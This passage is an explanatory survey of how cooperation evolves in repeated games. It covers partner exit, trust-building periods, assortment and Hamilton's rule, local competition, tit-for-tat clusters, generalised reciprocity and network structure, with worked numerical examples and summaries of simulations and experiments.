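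Public goods raise the same difficulty, because people who contribute nothing still benefit from them. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a game in which players can also send money to reward contributors. These rewards do not sustain cooperation, because paying them is also voluntary and a permanent defector saves money by never paying. Cooperation can survive if the group can fine people who do not contribute. It can also survive if an outside employer with enough money rewards contributors, as long as everyone knows that the employer is not a permanent defector.

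## What changes when players can leave a partner?

When players can leave, victims can escape a cheat, but cheats can also leave before they are punished, so no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round with every new partner. In simulations, however, more cooperation evolved when players could leave than when they could not. Experiments with people have given mixed results.

In the basic model, either partner can end a match after any round. Players without a partner enter a matching pool and are paired at random before the next round, without knowing how their new partners behaved before. The continuation probability δ is now the chance that nothing outside the players' control separates a pair. Players whose match ends continue with someone else, so the useful measure is a player's average payoff per round. The population is also too large for contagion to work, because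 the defections set off by one player would never reach that player.

### Hit and run

If everyone else cooperates immediately with each new partner, a player who defects in the first round of each match and then leaves earns 3 every round, while the others earn at most 2. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) study this behavior in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the 2008 working paper, they prove that in any equilibrium at least some players must defect in the first round of a match.

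Tit-for-tat and grim trigger therefore stop being equilibria. A higher δ doesn't help, because a hit-and-run player defects and leaves before the second round. A population of only hit-and-run defectors, however, is in equilibrium.

### Making a new start costly

Cooperation can survive if every new relationship starts with a period of mutual defection. A trust-building strategy defects for the first few rounds with each new partner and then cooperates. It leaves if the partner cooperates too early or defects later. Players show good faith by staying through this initial period even though they could leave.

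Take a waiting period of one round. A player who is already cooperating with her partner can gain c = 1 by defecting. Her partner then leaves, and she spends the next round in mutual defection with someone new, earning 0 instead of b − c = 2. She would have earned that 2 only if her old match had survived, which has probability δ. If it had broken up anyway, she would be starting again in either case. She therefore has no reason to defect if

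δ(b − c) ≥ c,

or δ ≥ c/(b − c), which is one half in the running example. At δ = 0.8, she would gain 1 and lose 1.6.

The same threshold applies to AllD. A defector among one-round trust-builders earns nothing in the first round of a match and 3 in the second, if there is one, and then loses the partner. At δ = 0.8, the defector earns an average of 2.4 per match over an average of 1.8 rounds, or 1.33 per round, while trust-builders average 1.6 per round.

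If nobody can leave and players defect once before following grim trigger, their incentives once cooperation starts are the same as under ordinary grim trigger, so the threshold for δ is again c/b, or one third. If players can leave, this strategy also needs a δ of at least one half, because a cheat will leave before being punished.

A longer waiting period makes cheating more expensive. With T rounds of waiting, a cheat loses b − c in each of the next T rounds that the old match would have lasted, so the condition becomes

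(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(b − c) ≥ c.

| Rounds of waiting (T) | Lowest δ for cooperation | Average payoff per round at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is high enough | 2 (not an equilibrium) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.02 |

The threshold approaches one third as the waiting period grows, but players then spend more of their time defecting. These values agree with the general condition that Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) prove in the working-paper version of *Repeated games with partner choice*, which for c = 1 is b ≥ (1 − δᵀ⁺¹)/(δ − δᵀ⁺¹).

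### Would new partners skip the wait?

Two new partners would both prefer to cooperate straight away. If everyone else insists on a waiting round before cooperating, the pair can safely skip theirs at δ = 0.8, because a cheat would still have to go through one with the next partner. But if every pair skips the waiting round, cheats lose nothing by starting again with someone new, so cheating and leaving becomes profitable.

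Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, avoided this difficulty by assuming that some people care only about the present and always cheat. This gives patient players a reason to be careful with a new partner. Suppose only 20% of people in the matching pool are patient, and partners can choose how much is at stake. If full cooperation in the first round earns a patient player 2 with another patient player and loses her 1 to a cheat, her average payoff is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. At a tenth of the stakes, she would lose only 0.04 on average and still find out whether her partner cheats.

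When players can leave a partner, habitual cheats make cooperation possible, although they ruin it among anonymous strangers who cannot choose whom to keep. There must be enough cheats to make people wary of starting again with someone new.

In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023), Ghosh and Ray connect this theory with lending in poorer countries. Some lenders start new clients with a small "testing loan", and studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that borrowers got better terms as the relationship went on. The pattern fits the theory, but lenders might do the same simply because they learn over time which borrowers can repay.

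Other losses can replace the waiting period. Ghosh and Ray discuss expensive gifts between new partners, which work only if a gift is worth less to the recipient than to the giver, because otherwise two partners who exchange gifts lose nothing. The time it takes to find a new partner can have a similar effect, as unemployment does for a worker who loses a job for shirking. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* shows that departing partners can shorten the next waiting period by writing each other references, even if nobody can verify the letters.

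### When cooperators and defectors coexist

Some players can cooperate immediately if others do not, because a player who loses a good partner may then get a worse one. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 55, cheating a cooperator pays 60, and a pair has about a 90% chance of surviving each round. In a stable mixture, nearly nine in ten players in the matching pool cooperate at once and the rest wait one round. Everyone earns an average of about 54 in this mixture, compared with about 50 if all players waited.

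This mixture requires the temptation to cheat to be small. In the running example with δ = 0.8, players who wait one round earn more than those who cooperate at once, whatever the share of each.

Cooperators can also coexist with outright defectors. In 2004, the biologist Athena Aktipis studied a rule called Walk Away, which *Principles of cooperation across systems* summarises as staying if things are good and leaving otherwise. Players who follow it cooperate and never retaliate. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo analysed a wider set of strategies in *The option to leave* (2010). They found that defectors could coexist with players who leave when a partner defects, as *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) reports.

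The running example shows how this works. Suppose a share x of the matching pool follows Walk Away and the rest hit and run. Two Walk Away players stay together for an average of five rounds and earn 10 each. A match with a hit-and-run player lasts one round and costs the cooperator 1. The average payoffs per round are

- Walk Away: (10x − (1 − x)) / (5x + (1 − x))
- hit and run: 3x

The two strategies earn the same when x is one sixth or one half. Walk Away players spend less time in the matching pool than hit-and-run players do, so at these values they make up 25% and 75% of the whole population. Between those two shares, Walk Away players earn more and spread, so if they start above 25%, they settle at 75%.

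The next table gives the results of the same calculation for other pairs of strategies, with δ = 0.8. Trust-builders wait one round.

| Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators needed to start | Share at which they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, in fixed pairs | AllD | 12.5% | 100% |
| Walk Away | AllD, never leaving | 3% | 97% |
| Walk Away | Defect once and leave | 25% | 75% |
| Trust-builders | AllD, never leaving | 5% | 100% |
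| Trust-builders | Defect once and leave | Any | 100% |
| Trust-builders | Defect twice and leave | 17% | 100% |

The option to leave helps cooperators most against defectors who stay with their partners. Cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, who end up paired mostly with other defectors. Defectors who keep moving are more dangerous because they return to the pool of unmatched players as soon as they have cheated someone.

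A third strategy could destabilize some of these outcomes. In the population with 75% Walk Away players, for example, a lone trust-builder earns the same 1.5 per round as everyone else, but two trust-builders average 1.6 when they meet, so the strategy can spread.

Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, let players live alone after a separation and found that this helped cooperation when the payoff from living alone was neither too high nor too low. In the running example, nobody would want a partner if that payoff were above 2, and if it were below 0, even a partner who always defects would be better than none.

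### Simulations with unrestricted strategies

The calculations above compare a few strategies chosen in advance. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) let strategies evolve freely. As in García and van Veelen's simulations, each strategy was a finite state automaton, a simple program that mutations could change or extend. In the new simulations, a strategy could also leave its partner, as well as cooperate or defect.

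Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with and without the option to leave, for benefits between 1 and 6 times the cost and values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95. About one mutation occurred for every 250 times one player's offspring replaced another player. The level of cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it in every case, and 42% higher on average across all cases.

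Graser and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact figure, because it depends on their decision to stop at a benefit of 6. The difference would have been larger had they stopped at 5 and slightly smaller at 7. The 42% increase is relative, not in percentage points. Even with the option to leave, cooperation averaged no more than 78.5% for any combination of benefit and δ. They found the same overall pattern when they changed how mutations worked.

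One reason for the increase is that leaving creates assortment: cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. Using the running example's values of b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, Graser and colleagues compare one-round trust-builders with players who also wait one round but punish by grim trigger instead of leaving. A very rare AllD player earns more against the trust-builders, 1.33 per round instead of 0.48, because they leave and the defector can then cheat someone else. But when defectors are common, they fill the matching pool and mostly meet each other. Trust-builders can therefore spread from about 5% of the population, while the grim-trigger version needs 12.5%, the same as tit-for-tat.

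Leaving is also usually the better response for the victim. A victim who stays and defects too earns 0 until the match ends. One who leaves may find a cooperator, but may also lose 1 to another defector. In the running example, Graser and colleagues' formulas imply that staying is better only if more than 91% of the matching pool always defects. When defectors are that common, they earn more than either kind of cooperator.

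The option to leave does not prevent indirect invasions. Players who never punish can still spread by chance among trust-builders, which then lets defectors invade. If defectors arrive while some trust-builders remain, assortment helps the trust-builders recover. This effect matters only when mutations are frequent enough for all three strategies to be present at once.

Populations also escaped from universal defection sooner when players could leave. Among defectors, someone who leaves after every round earns the same as everyone else, so this habit can spread by chance. A few trust-builders can then invade. They lose nothing in the first round, when everyone defects, and when two of them meet, they stay together and cooperate. This can happen at any δ. If players cannot leave, cooperators depend on partners returning their cooperation later, which benefits them only if δ is high enough.

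These simulations assume that players never make mistakes and can find a new partner immediately. Mistakes could reduce the advantage of leaving, since a single accidental defection would end a good match.

### Moving away

An earlier simulation gave a similar result for players who could move away from bad neighbours. In *Agent Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperative Communities*, Majeski, Linden and colleagues (1999) placed 60 players on a 400-cell grid, where each played with anyone in the four adjacent cells. Players with a negative payoff sometimes moved to an empty cell. Stable cooperation developed in 80% of the 60 runs with movement and 37% of the 30 runs without it.

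Movement mainly helped cooperation last. Without it, 43% of runs alternated between long periods of cooperation and sudden collapses, compared with 5% of runs with movement. But when Majeski and colleagues raised dissatisfied players' average chance of moving from 1% to 10%, cooperation never developed, because players moved too often for groups of cooperators to form.

### Networks that players build themselves

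Players who can have several partners at once may not need a waiting period. *Emergence of Cooperation in Anonymous Social Networks Through Social Capital* (Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers, 2010) models an online community where people form links with strangers and can always return under a new name. Immorlica, Lucier and Rogers developed the model further in *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks* (2013). Each player can offer a fixed number of links and receives offers from others. Players must make the same move with all their partners in each round, and they cut their links to anyone who defects.

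A newcomer starts with few partners, and a cooperator gradually gains more. Among very long-lived players, a cooperator eventually has offered half of her links, and others have offered her the rest. In the running example, she earns 2 from each link, or 4 for every link she offers. A defector earns 3 from each cooperative partner but loses all of them after every round, so he earns at most 3 for every link he offers. Universal cooperation is therefore stable, although universal defection is too.

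If the benefit is less than twice the cost, defecting is too profitable for everyone to cooperate. Lucier and colleagues find that cooperators and defectors can then coexist. With a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 1, for example, their formula gives 75% cooperators. When the benefit is below about 1.6, cooperators also have to turn down some links from strangers. This reduces everyone's earnings but hurts defectors more, because they constantly need new partners.

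### What people do when they can leave

In experiments on networks, people cooperate more when they can change their partners often enough. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis reported this in 2011 in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*. Each participant chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or with none. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled it at random, and when participants could change their links only occasionally. Cooperation stayed high when participants could change links frequently, because they tended to drop defectors and connect with cooperators.

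Unlike players in the basic exit model, participants in that experiment could see how potential partners had behaved. The result therefore combines the effects of leaving and reputation.

Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann found in 2014 that when switching partners had a cost, participants switched less often but cooperated just as much.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested whether computer programs could help people choose their partners. They had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included the programs. Where the programs intervened in partner choice, using only information about their own part of the network, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. This shows that changing who is connected to whom can raise cooperation, but not that people would achieve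 the same increase by themselves.

For leaving to support cooperation, people need to be able to drop one partner without losing the others. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which participants could change partners only by moving to a different place. Being able to move did not seem to increase cooperation, and moving away from a defector also meant leaving any cooperators nearby. Majeski and colleagues' simulated players faced the same limitation, but they moved rarely and had thousands of rounds to form stable groups.

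The evidence that leaving helps cooperation is weaker for pairs. Wilson and Wu (2017), in *At-Will Relationships*, gave participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the option to walk away, and varied how much they would earn if they did. When both partners would earn the same amount by leaving, the size of that amount made little difference to how much they cooperated, but it did affect whether they punished defection by defecting in return or by walking away. They largely chose whichever was in their own interest.

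In two other experiments, people did better when leaving was difficult or impossible. *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* describes a business game in which pairs earned more on average if they had to stay together than if they could separate and find new partners. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) asked pairs to contribute to a joint project whose results depended partly on chance, so a bad result did not prove that a partner had cheated. Participants were better off overall when barriers to leaving were high. When barriers were low, too many people left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and did not want to be the only one still contributing.

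## How often must cooperators meet one another?

In a one-off donation game, cooperation spreads if a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's by more than c/b. In the running example, the gap must exceed one third. If pairs stay together with probability δ = 0.8 after each round and cooperators play tit-for-tat, a gap of just over 9 percentage points is enough. These thresholds rise when neighbours also compete with each other for places to live and breed, sometimes so high that cooperation cannot spread.

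### Hamilton's rule

Assortment, r, is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. In *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) used a simple model in which each player meets their own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If 40% of people cooperate and r = 0.25, a cooperator meets cooperators 55% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4) and a defector meets them 30% of the time (0.75 × 0.4). A high share of cooperators does not by itself produce assortment. If 90% of people cooperate and everyone meets at random, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators 90% of the time, so r is 0.

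If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

- cooperators: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- defectors: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so cooperators earn more if

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who proposed it in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. The share x drops out, so a single rare cooperator faces the same test as a large majority. The replicator equation becomes

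dx/dt = (rb − c) x(1 − x).

Raising the benefit b did not slow the decline of cooperation under random matching, but it helps cooperators under assortment because some of the benefit goes to other cooperators. In the running example with r = 0.5, cooperators rise from 1% to 50% of the population in 9.2 units of time.

### What brings cooperators together

Kinship is the best-known cause. If a rare gene makes its carriers cooperate, a carrier's full sibling has about a one-in-two chance of inheriting the same copy. The chance is one in four for half-siblings and one in eight for first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a full sibling passes the test (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1), but helping a half-sibling fails it (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). According to a well-known story, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers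 at which the benefit, weighted by relatedness, equals the cost.

Limited movement has a similar effect. If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives, so an individual who helps whoever is nearby will often help a fellow cooperator without having to recognise one. People can produce the same pattern by copying their neighbours, even when they are unrelated.

Cooperators can also recognise one another by a tag. Biologists call this a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, cite work showing that these systems are rather unstable because mutants can grow the beard without helping. Assortment also arises when players leave bad partners, as in the simulations by Graser and colleagues.

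When players use tags or can leave their partners, r usually changes as cooperators become more or less common. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom 2003) addresses this by counting mixed meetings. Each meeting between a cooperator and a defector counts once for each side, so both types must have the same number of them. A defector's chance of meeting a cooperator is therefore always (1 − r)x, whatever process brings people together, and the cooperators' share grows whenever rb > c at the current value of r.

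Suppose that each player looks either trustworthy or untrustworthy, that appearances are right 90% of the time, and that everyone pairs up with someone who looks the same. When half the population cooperates, r is 0.64. When almost everyone defects, most of the people who look trustworthy are defectors too, so r is close to 0. It is also close to 0 when almost everyone cooperates. In the running example, cooperators increase only while they make up between 8% and 92% of the population. Below 8% they die out, and from any higher starting point they settle at 92%.

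### When neighbours are also competitors

Hamilton's rule in this simple form assumes that everyone competes with everyone else to reproduce. Limited movement often breaks that assumption, because the neighbours who receive help also compete for the same nesting sites or plots of land.

Suppose two villages are the same size, and people meet at random within their own village. In the first village, 80% of people cooperate, and in the second, 20% do.

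| | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First village | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Second village | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average over both | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Cooperators earn more on average because most of them live in the first village. Assortment is 0.36, slightly above the threshold. If children from both villages compete for all the available land, cooperation spreads. But if each village has a fixed number of plots and only its own children can inherit them, the first village gains nothing from being richer. Within each village, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, so cooperation declines in both.

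Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, modelled a population divided into many patches of fixed size, where some offspring stay in the patch where they were born. When fewer offspring leave, neighbours are more closely related, which favours helping, but they also compete more with each other, which opposes it. In this model the two effects cancelled exactly at every rate of movement, so selection favoured helping only when it would also have done so in a fully mixed population.

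Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin reached a similar conclusion by simulation in the same year, in *Can altruism evolve in purely viscous populations?* Offspring in their model always settled next to their parents. Altruists formed productive clusters, but these clusters could not send their extra offspring elsewhere, and selfish neighbours invaded them. Matthijs van Veelen calls this the cancellation effect in his lecture slides *Good and Evil*.

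Partial cancellation raises the threshold without making cooperation impossible. An act of help creates a net gain of b − c, which lets the players involved leave more offspring, who then displace others. Suppose a share a of those displaced are neighbours, and that they resemble the helper as much as the partner does. Cooperation then spreads if

rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0.

| Share of competition that is local (a) | Lowest r for cooperation (b = 3, c = 1) |
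|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | None is high enough |

Cooperation does best when individuals help locally and compete over a wider area. Rankin and Taborsky give the example of animals that help each other before they disperse, so that relatives are together when they help and scattered when they compete. Competition between relatives also cancels less of the benefit of helping when a cluster has room to grow, because its extra offspring can settle on empty land. Among people, imitating others from across a wide area is equivalent to competing over one.

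Griffin, West and Buckling tested both effects in 2004 with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases molecules that collect iron for any cell nearby. More of this cooperation evolved when the cells growing together were closely related, but relatedness mattered less when competition was more local. Something similar happens in nature among fig wasps. Males of some species fight over mates inside the fig where they hatched. Brothers in the same fig compete for the same females, so a male that spares his brother helps a direct rival. West and colleagues reported in 2001 that the amount of fighting across species did not depend on how closely the males were related.

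The share of competition that is local varies among species. Rankin and Taborsky note that competition between relatives is common, so r alone is not enough to predict whether cooperation will spread. The calculations below assume population-wide competition.

### Clusters of tit-for-tat players

Repetition lowers the amount of assortment that cooperators need. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players appear in a large population of AllD players, and that a pair who meet stay together with continuation probability δ. A tit-for-tat player meets another with probability r and a defector otherwise, so she earns on average

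r(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − r)c.

The defectors almost always meet each other and earn about 0. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if

r > c(1 − δ)/(b − cδ).

| Continuation probability (δ) | Lowest r with tit-for-tat | Share needed to start under random matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Cannot spread |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

At δ = 0.8, a tit-for-tat player gains 10 from meeting another tit-for-tat player and loses only 1 from meeting a defector, so one meeting with a fellow tit-for-tat player offsets ten with defectors. At δ = 0, the gain falls to 2, which offsets only two meetings with defectors.

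The required r is slightly lower than the share of tit-for-tat players needed under random matching because hardly any defectors meet tit-for-tat players when those players are very rare but clustered. In a well-mixed population with 12.5% tit-for-tat players, defectors meet them too and earn 3 from each.

Robert Axelrod and Hamilton made the original calculation in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the 1981 article that Axelrod later expanded into his book. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. With δ = 0.9, the expected totals are

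- two tit-for-tat players: 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 each
- two defectors: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 each
- tit-for-tat against a defector: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

If a share p of a newcomer's meetings are with other members of the cluster, she earns 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A tit-for-tat player who deals with twenty people needs only one of them to be another tit-for-tat player. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has the same threshold at δ = 0.9, because the two games differ only in what a defector gains by cheating, and almost none of the surrounding defectors meet anyone they could cheat.

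Clustering makes defectors worse off in a population of tit-for-tat players. A defector gets 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 from a tit-for-tat partner and 10 from another defector, both far below the 30 that tit-for-tat players earn with each other. Axelrod compared this asymmetry to a ratchet, since a small cluster can establish cooperation but not defection. However, cooperation can still be lost through indirect invasions.

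### Letting any strategy evolve

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) studies what happens when any strategy can appear as a mutant. It represents strategies as finite automata. Each state of an automaton specifies a move, cooperate or defect, and which state follows each of the partner's possible moves. AllD needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two. With a fixed starting state, there are 64 two-state automata and 5,832 three-state automata, and many of these behave identically in most populations.

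Van Veelen and colleagues found that populations without assortment kept moving between cooperation and defection, with defection substantially more common. Indirect invasions were again the reason. Adding a small amount of assortment to a repeated game raised cooperation to high levels through conditional strategies, which cooperate only with partners who do the same.

In the running example, with δ = 0.8, a little assortment has a large effect because it helps a population move away from universal defection and also makes cooperation harder to undermine.

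| Assortment (r) | Share of tit-for-tat needed to invade AllD | Share of AllC among tit-for-tat players that lets AllD invade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 63% |
| 0.1 | Any | 68% |
| 0.2 | Any | 79% |
| 0.3 | Any | 94% |

The last column rises because rare defectors meet each other more often than they would by chance, so they meet fewer people they can exploit. At r = 0.2, a defector cannot profit until AllC has drifted to almost four fifths of the population. Above r = 1/3, AllD cannot invade even a population entirely of AllC.

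### Which strategies win where

*Good and Evil* divides the combinations of r and δ into four regions, according to which equilibria exist. One can find the boundaries for the running example by taking a population with a single strategy and checking whether any rare mutant, meeting its own kind with probability r, would earn more than the residents.

| Region | r at δ = 0.2 | r at δ = 0.8 | Strategies that can resist every rare mutant |
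|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Below 0.20 | None | Only strategies that always defect with their own kind |
| Multiple equilibria | 0.20 to 0.29 | Below 0.09 | AllD, and reciprocators such as grim trigger |
| Multiple equilibria, all with some cooperation | 0.29 to 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.82 | Reciprocators, including some that cooperate only part of the time |
| Full cooperation | Above 0.43 | Above 0.82 | Only strategies that always cooperate with their own kind |

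When δ is 0, the two middle regions disappear and the outcome depends only on Hamilton's rule, with no cooperation when r is below one third and full cooperation when it is above. When r is 0, the boundary is the familiar threshold for a fixed pair, which requires δ to be above c/b.

Unconditional cooperation needs surprisingly high assortment when games are long. AllC can resist AllD once r is above one third, but other mutants are more dangerous. One such mutant defects in the first round, then cooperates if its partner also defected and keeps defecting if its partner cooperated. Two of these mutants cooperate with each other after the first round and earn 8 each at δ = 0.8. Against AllC, the mutant earns 15. At r = 0.5 it averages 11.5, compared with 10 for the residents, and AllC can resist it only when r is above about 0.71. Grim trigger resists it at any r because it never cooperates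 again after the mutant's opening defection.

More repetition can also reduce cooperation when population structure already makes cooperation very likely, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society summary of the research. This happens because reciprocity can protect any pattern of behaviour, including a partly uncooperative one.

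When r = 0.5 and partners meet only once, Hamilton's rule holds and everyone ends up cooperating. If games instead continue with δ = 0.8, residents might defect for the first three rounds, cooperate afterwards, and never cooperate with anyone who departs from this pattern. They would each earn 5.1, about half of what full cooperation would give them. A mutant that cooperates from the start, and gives up on partners who do not, earns 10 with its own kind and loses 1 against a resident, for an average of 4.5. It cannot invade, so the wasteful custom can last. If residents defected for four rounds, they would earn only 4.1 and the mutant would displace them.

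Such customs limit what the theory can guarantee, but equilibrium payoffs still have a lower bound. At δ = 0.8, every equilibrium gives a payoff of at least 11r − 1, which is what a rare tit-for-tat player earns among defectors. This bound is 1.2 when r = 0.2 and 4.5 when r = 0.5. Assortment therefore rules out the worst equilibria first, while the choice among the better ones still depends on history and chance.

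Later work shows that the Max Planck summary goes too far in presenting population structure as necessary for high levels of cooperation. Nowak's 2026 simulations produced nearly full cooperation in well-mixed populations when mutations were frequent. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by two of the researchers behind the 2012 model, argues that cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they can be. A little assortment is one way to make cooperation common, with the advantage that it doesn't need a steady supply of new reciprocators.

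### Passing on a stranger's treatment

Tit-for-tat requires pairs to meet again. Under generalised reciprocity, a player treats the next person as the last one treated her, which takes almost no memory and no ability to recognise anyone. Rankin and Taborsky examined whether assortment could make this strategy succeed among strangers. In their model, players meet somebody new in every round. A generalised reciprocator cooperates in the first round with a fixed probability, then copies the last move she received, and competes against AllC and AllD.

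Without assortment, generalised reciprocity cannot resist both rivals, whatever the game's payoffs. This is because players who pass help on to strangers are no more likely than others to receive it.

Assortment does not sustain generalised reciprocity in the donation game either. Each act of help costs c, and with probability r the person who receives b is another generalised reciprocator, so each act is worth rb − c on average to players of this type. If the recipient passes the help on, that act is worth the same amount, so a longer chain increases the total gain or loss but cannot turn a loss into a gain. Generalised reciprocators therefore beat defectors only when rb > c, and in that case AllC does better still, because it starts more chains and never breaks one.

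In the running example with r = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, a rare tit-for-tat player among defectors gains 1.2 on average, while a rare generalised reciprocator who starts by cooperating loses about 0.5. Two tit-for-tat players who meet keep cooperating with each other for the rest of the game, but a generalised reciprocator depends on chance to meet a cooperator in every round.

Rankin and Taborsky found that generalised reciprocity can be stable if cooperation has diminishing returns, meaning that two people who help each other gain less than the sum of the separate effects of their help. Their example is writing a scientific paper together, which saves each author a lot of work but less than half, since both still have to discuss and proofread it. Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs also have this property. Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4. If these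 effects added up, each player would get 3 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but they get only 2 more.

Rankin and Taborsky's formula predicts that generalised reciprocity is stable when r is between 0.375 and 0.5, given those payoffs and an even chance of cooperating in the first round. Below that range defectors can invade, and above it unconditional cooperators can. The range is narrow, and few groups other than close relatives are likely to be that assorted.

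Generalised reciprocity has better prospects in the snowdrift game, in which two people stuck behind a snowdrift both want it cleared and share the work if both dig. Digging alone is better than staying stuck, so defection is not dominant. If clearing the road costs 1 and r is 0.2, the strategy is stable for benefits between 1.5 and 2.5 when players have an 80% chance of cooperating in the first round. When that chance is only 20%, it is not stable for any benefit above the cost.

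Animals and people do behave this way. Rutte and Taborsky found in 2007 that Norway rats were more likely to help an unfamiliar partner after other unfamiliar rats had helped them, and participants in Ghidoni and colleagues' turnpike experiment cooperated more after meeting a cooperator. Such behaviour may have evolved in small groups rather than among strangers. Earlier models had found that generalised reciprocity could evolve in small groups, among players who leave uncooperative groups, and along a line where each player meets only two neighbours. Rankin and Taborsky argue that all three arrangements create assortment. In small groups, help can also return to the individual who gave it, and in a group of two, generalised reciprocity is the same as tit-for-tat.

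## Do fixed neighbours in a network protect cooperation?

Fixed neighbours can protect even players who always cooperate, although such players die out in a well-mixed population. In the simplest models, this happens only if the benefit of helping is greater than its cost multiplied by the number of neighbours, and players copy one another in a particular way. Smaller benefits are enough when neighbours play repeated games. Most experiments have found that people cooperate no more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones, but most of these experiments used benefits too small for the models to predict a difference.

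### Clusters on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put AllC and AllD players on a square grid. In each round, everyone played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, then copied the neighbour who had earned most, unless they had earned more themselves. Cooperation stayed high. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea that networks protect cooperation to this model. In the version in Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics*, a player's neighbours are the eight surrounding cells, and the outcome depends only on the starting pattern and the payoffs.

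Suppose a large block of cooperators borders on defectors along a straight edge, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 8 | 16 |
| Cooperator on the edge | 5 | 7 |
| Defector just outside the edge | 3 | 9 |

The defector outside earns more than the cooperators it touches, so it keeps defecting. But each cooperator on the edge has neighbours in the row behind who earn 16, so it keeps cooperating and the edge stays where it is. The edge moves outwards only if edge cooperators earn more than the defectors they face. This requires 5b − 8c > 3b, which means the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

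A lone defector inside the block earns 24, and its eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then have fewer cooperators to exploit, and the best-paid of them earn only 15. Cooperators slightly farther away earn 16, so defection stops spreading.

At these payoffs, one accidental defection deep inside a block of cooperators leaves nine permanent defectors, while an accidental cooperator among defectors loses 8 and switches back at once. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive models, gives a rough limit for the survival of clusters that also works out to a benefit of four times the cost, and adds that noise tends to shrink the range in which they survive. Below that limit, regular blocks can hold their size, as in the example, but they cannot regrow after losses.

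### The b/c > k rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k (the degree). In their main model, called death-birth updating, a random player dies at each step and the neighbours compete for the empty place, with those who have higher payoffs more likely to fill it. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the model can also describe learning, where a random person decides to change strategy and copies a neighbour, favouring those who have done well.

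In a large population where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has the better chance of filling it if b is greater than kc. Players copy their neighbours' strategies, so neighbours tend to be alike. Each competitor has k − 1 other neighbours, and on average the cooperator has one more cooperator among them than the defector has. The cooperator therefore receives b more, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours.

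In the running example, b/c is 3. Unconditional cooperation can spread around a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four.

### Why the copying rule matters

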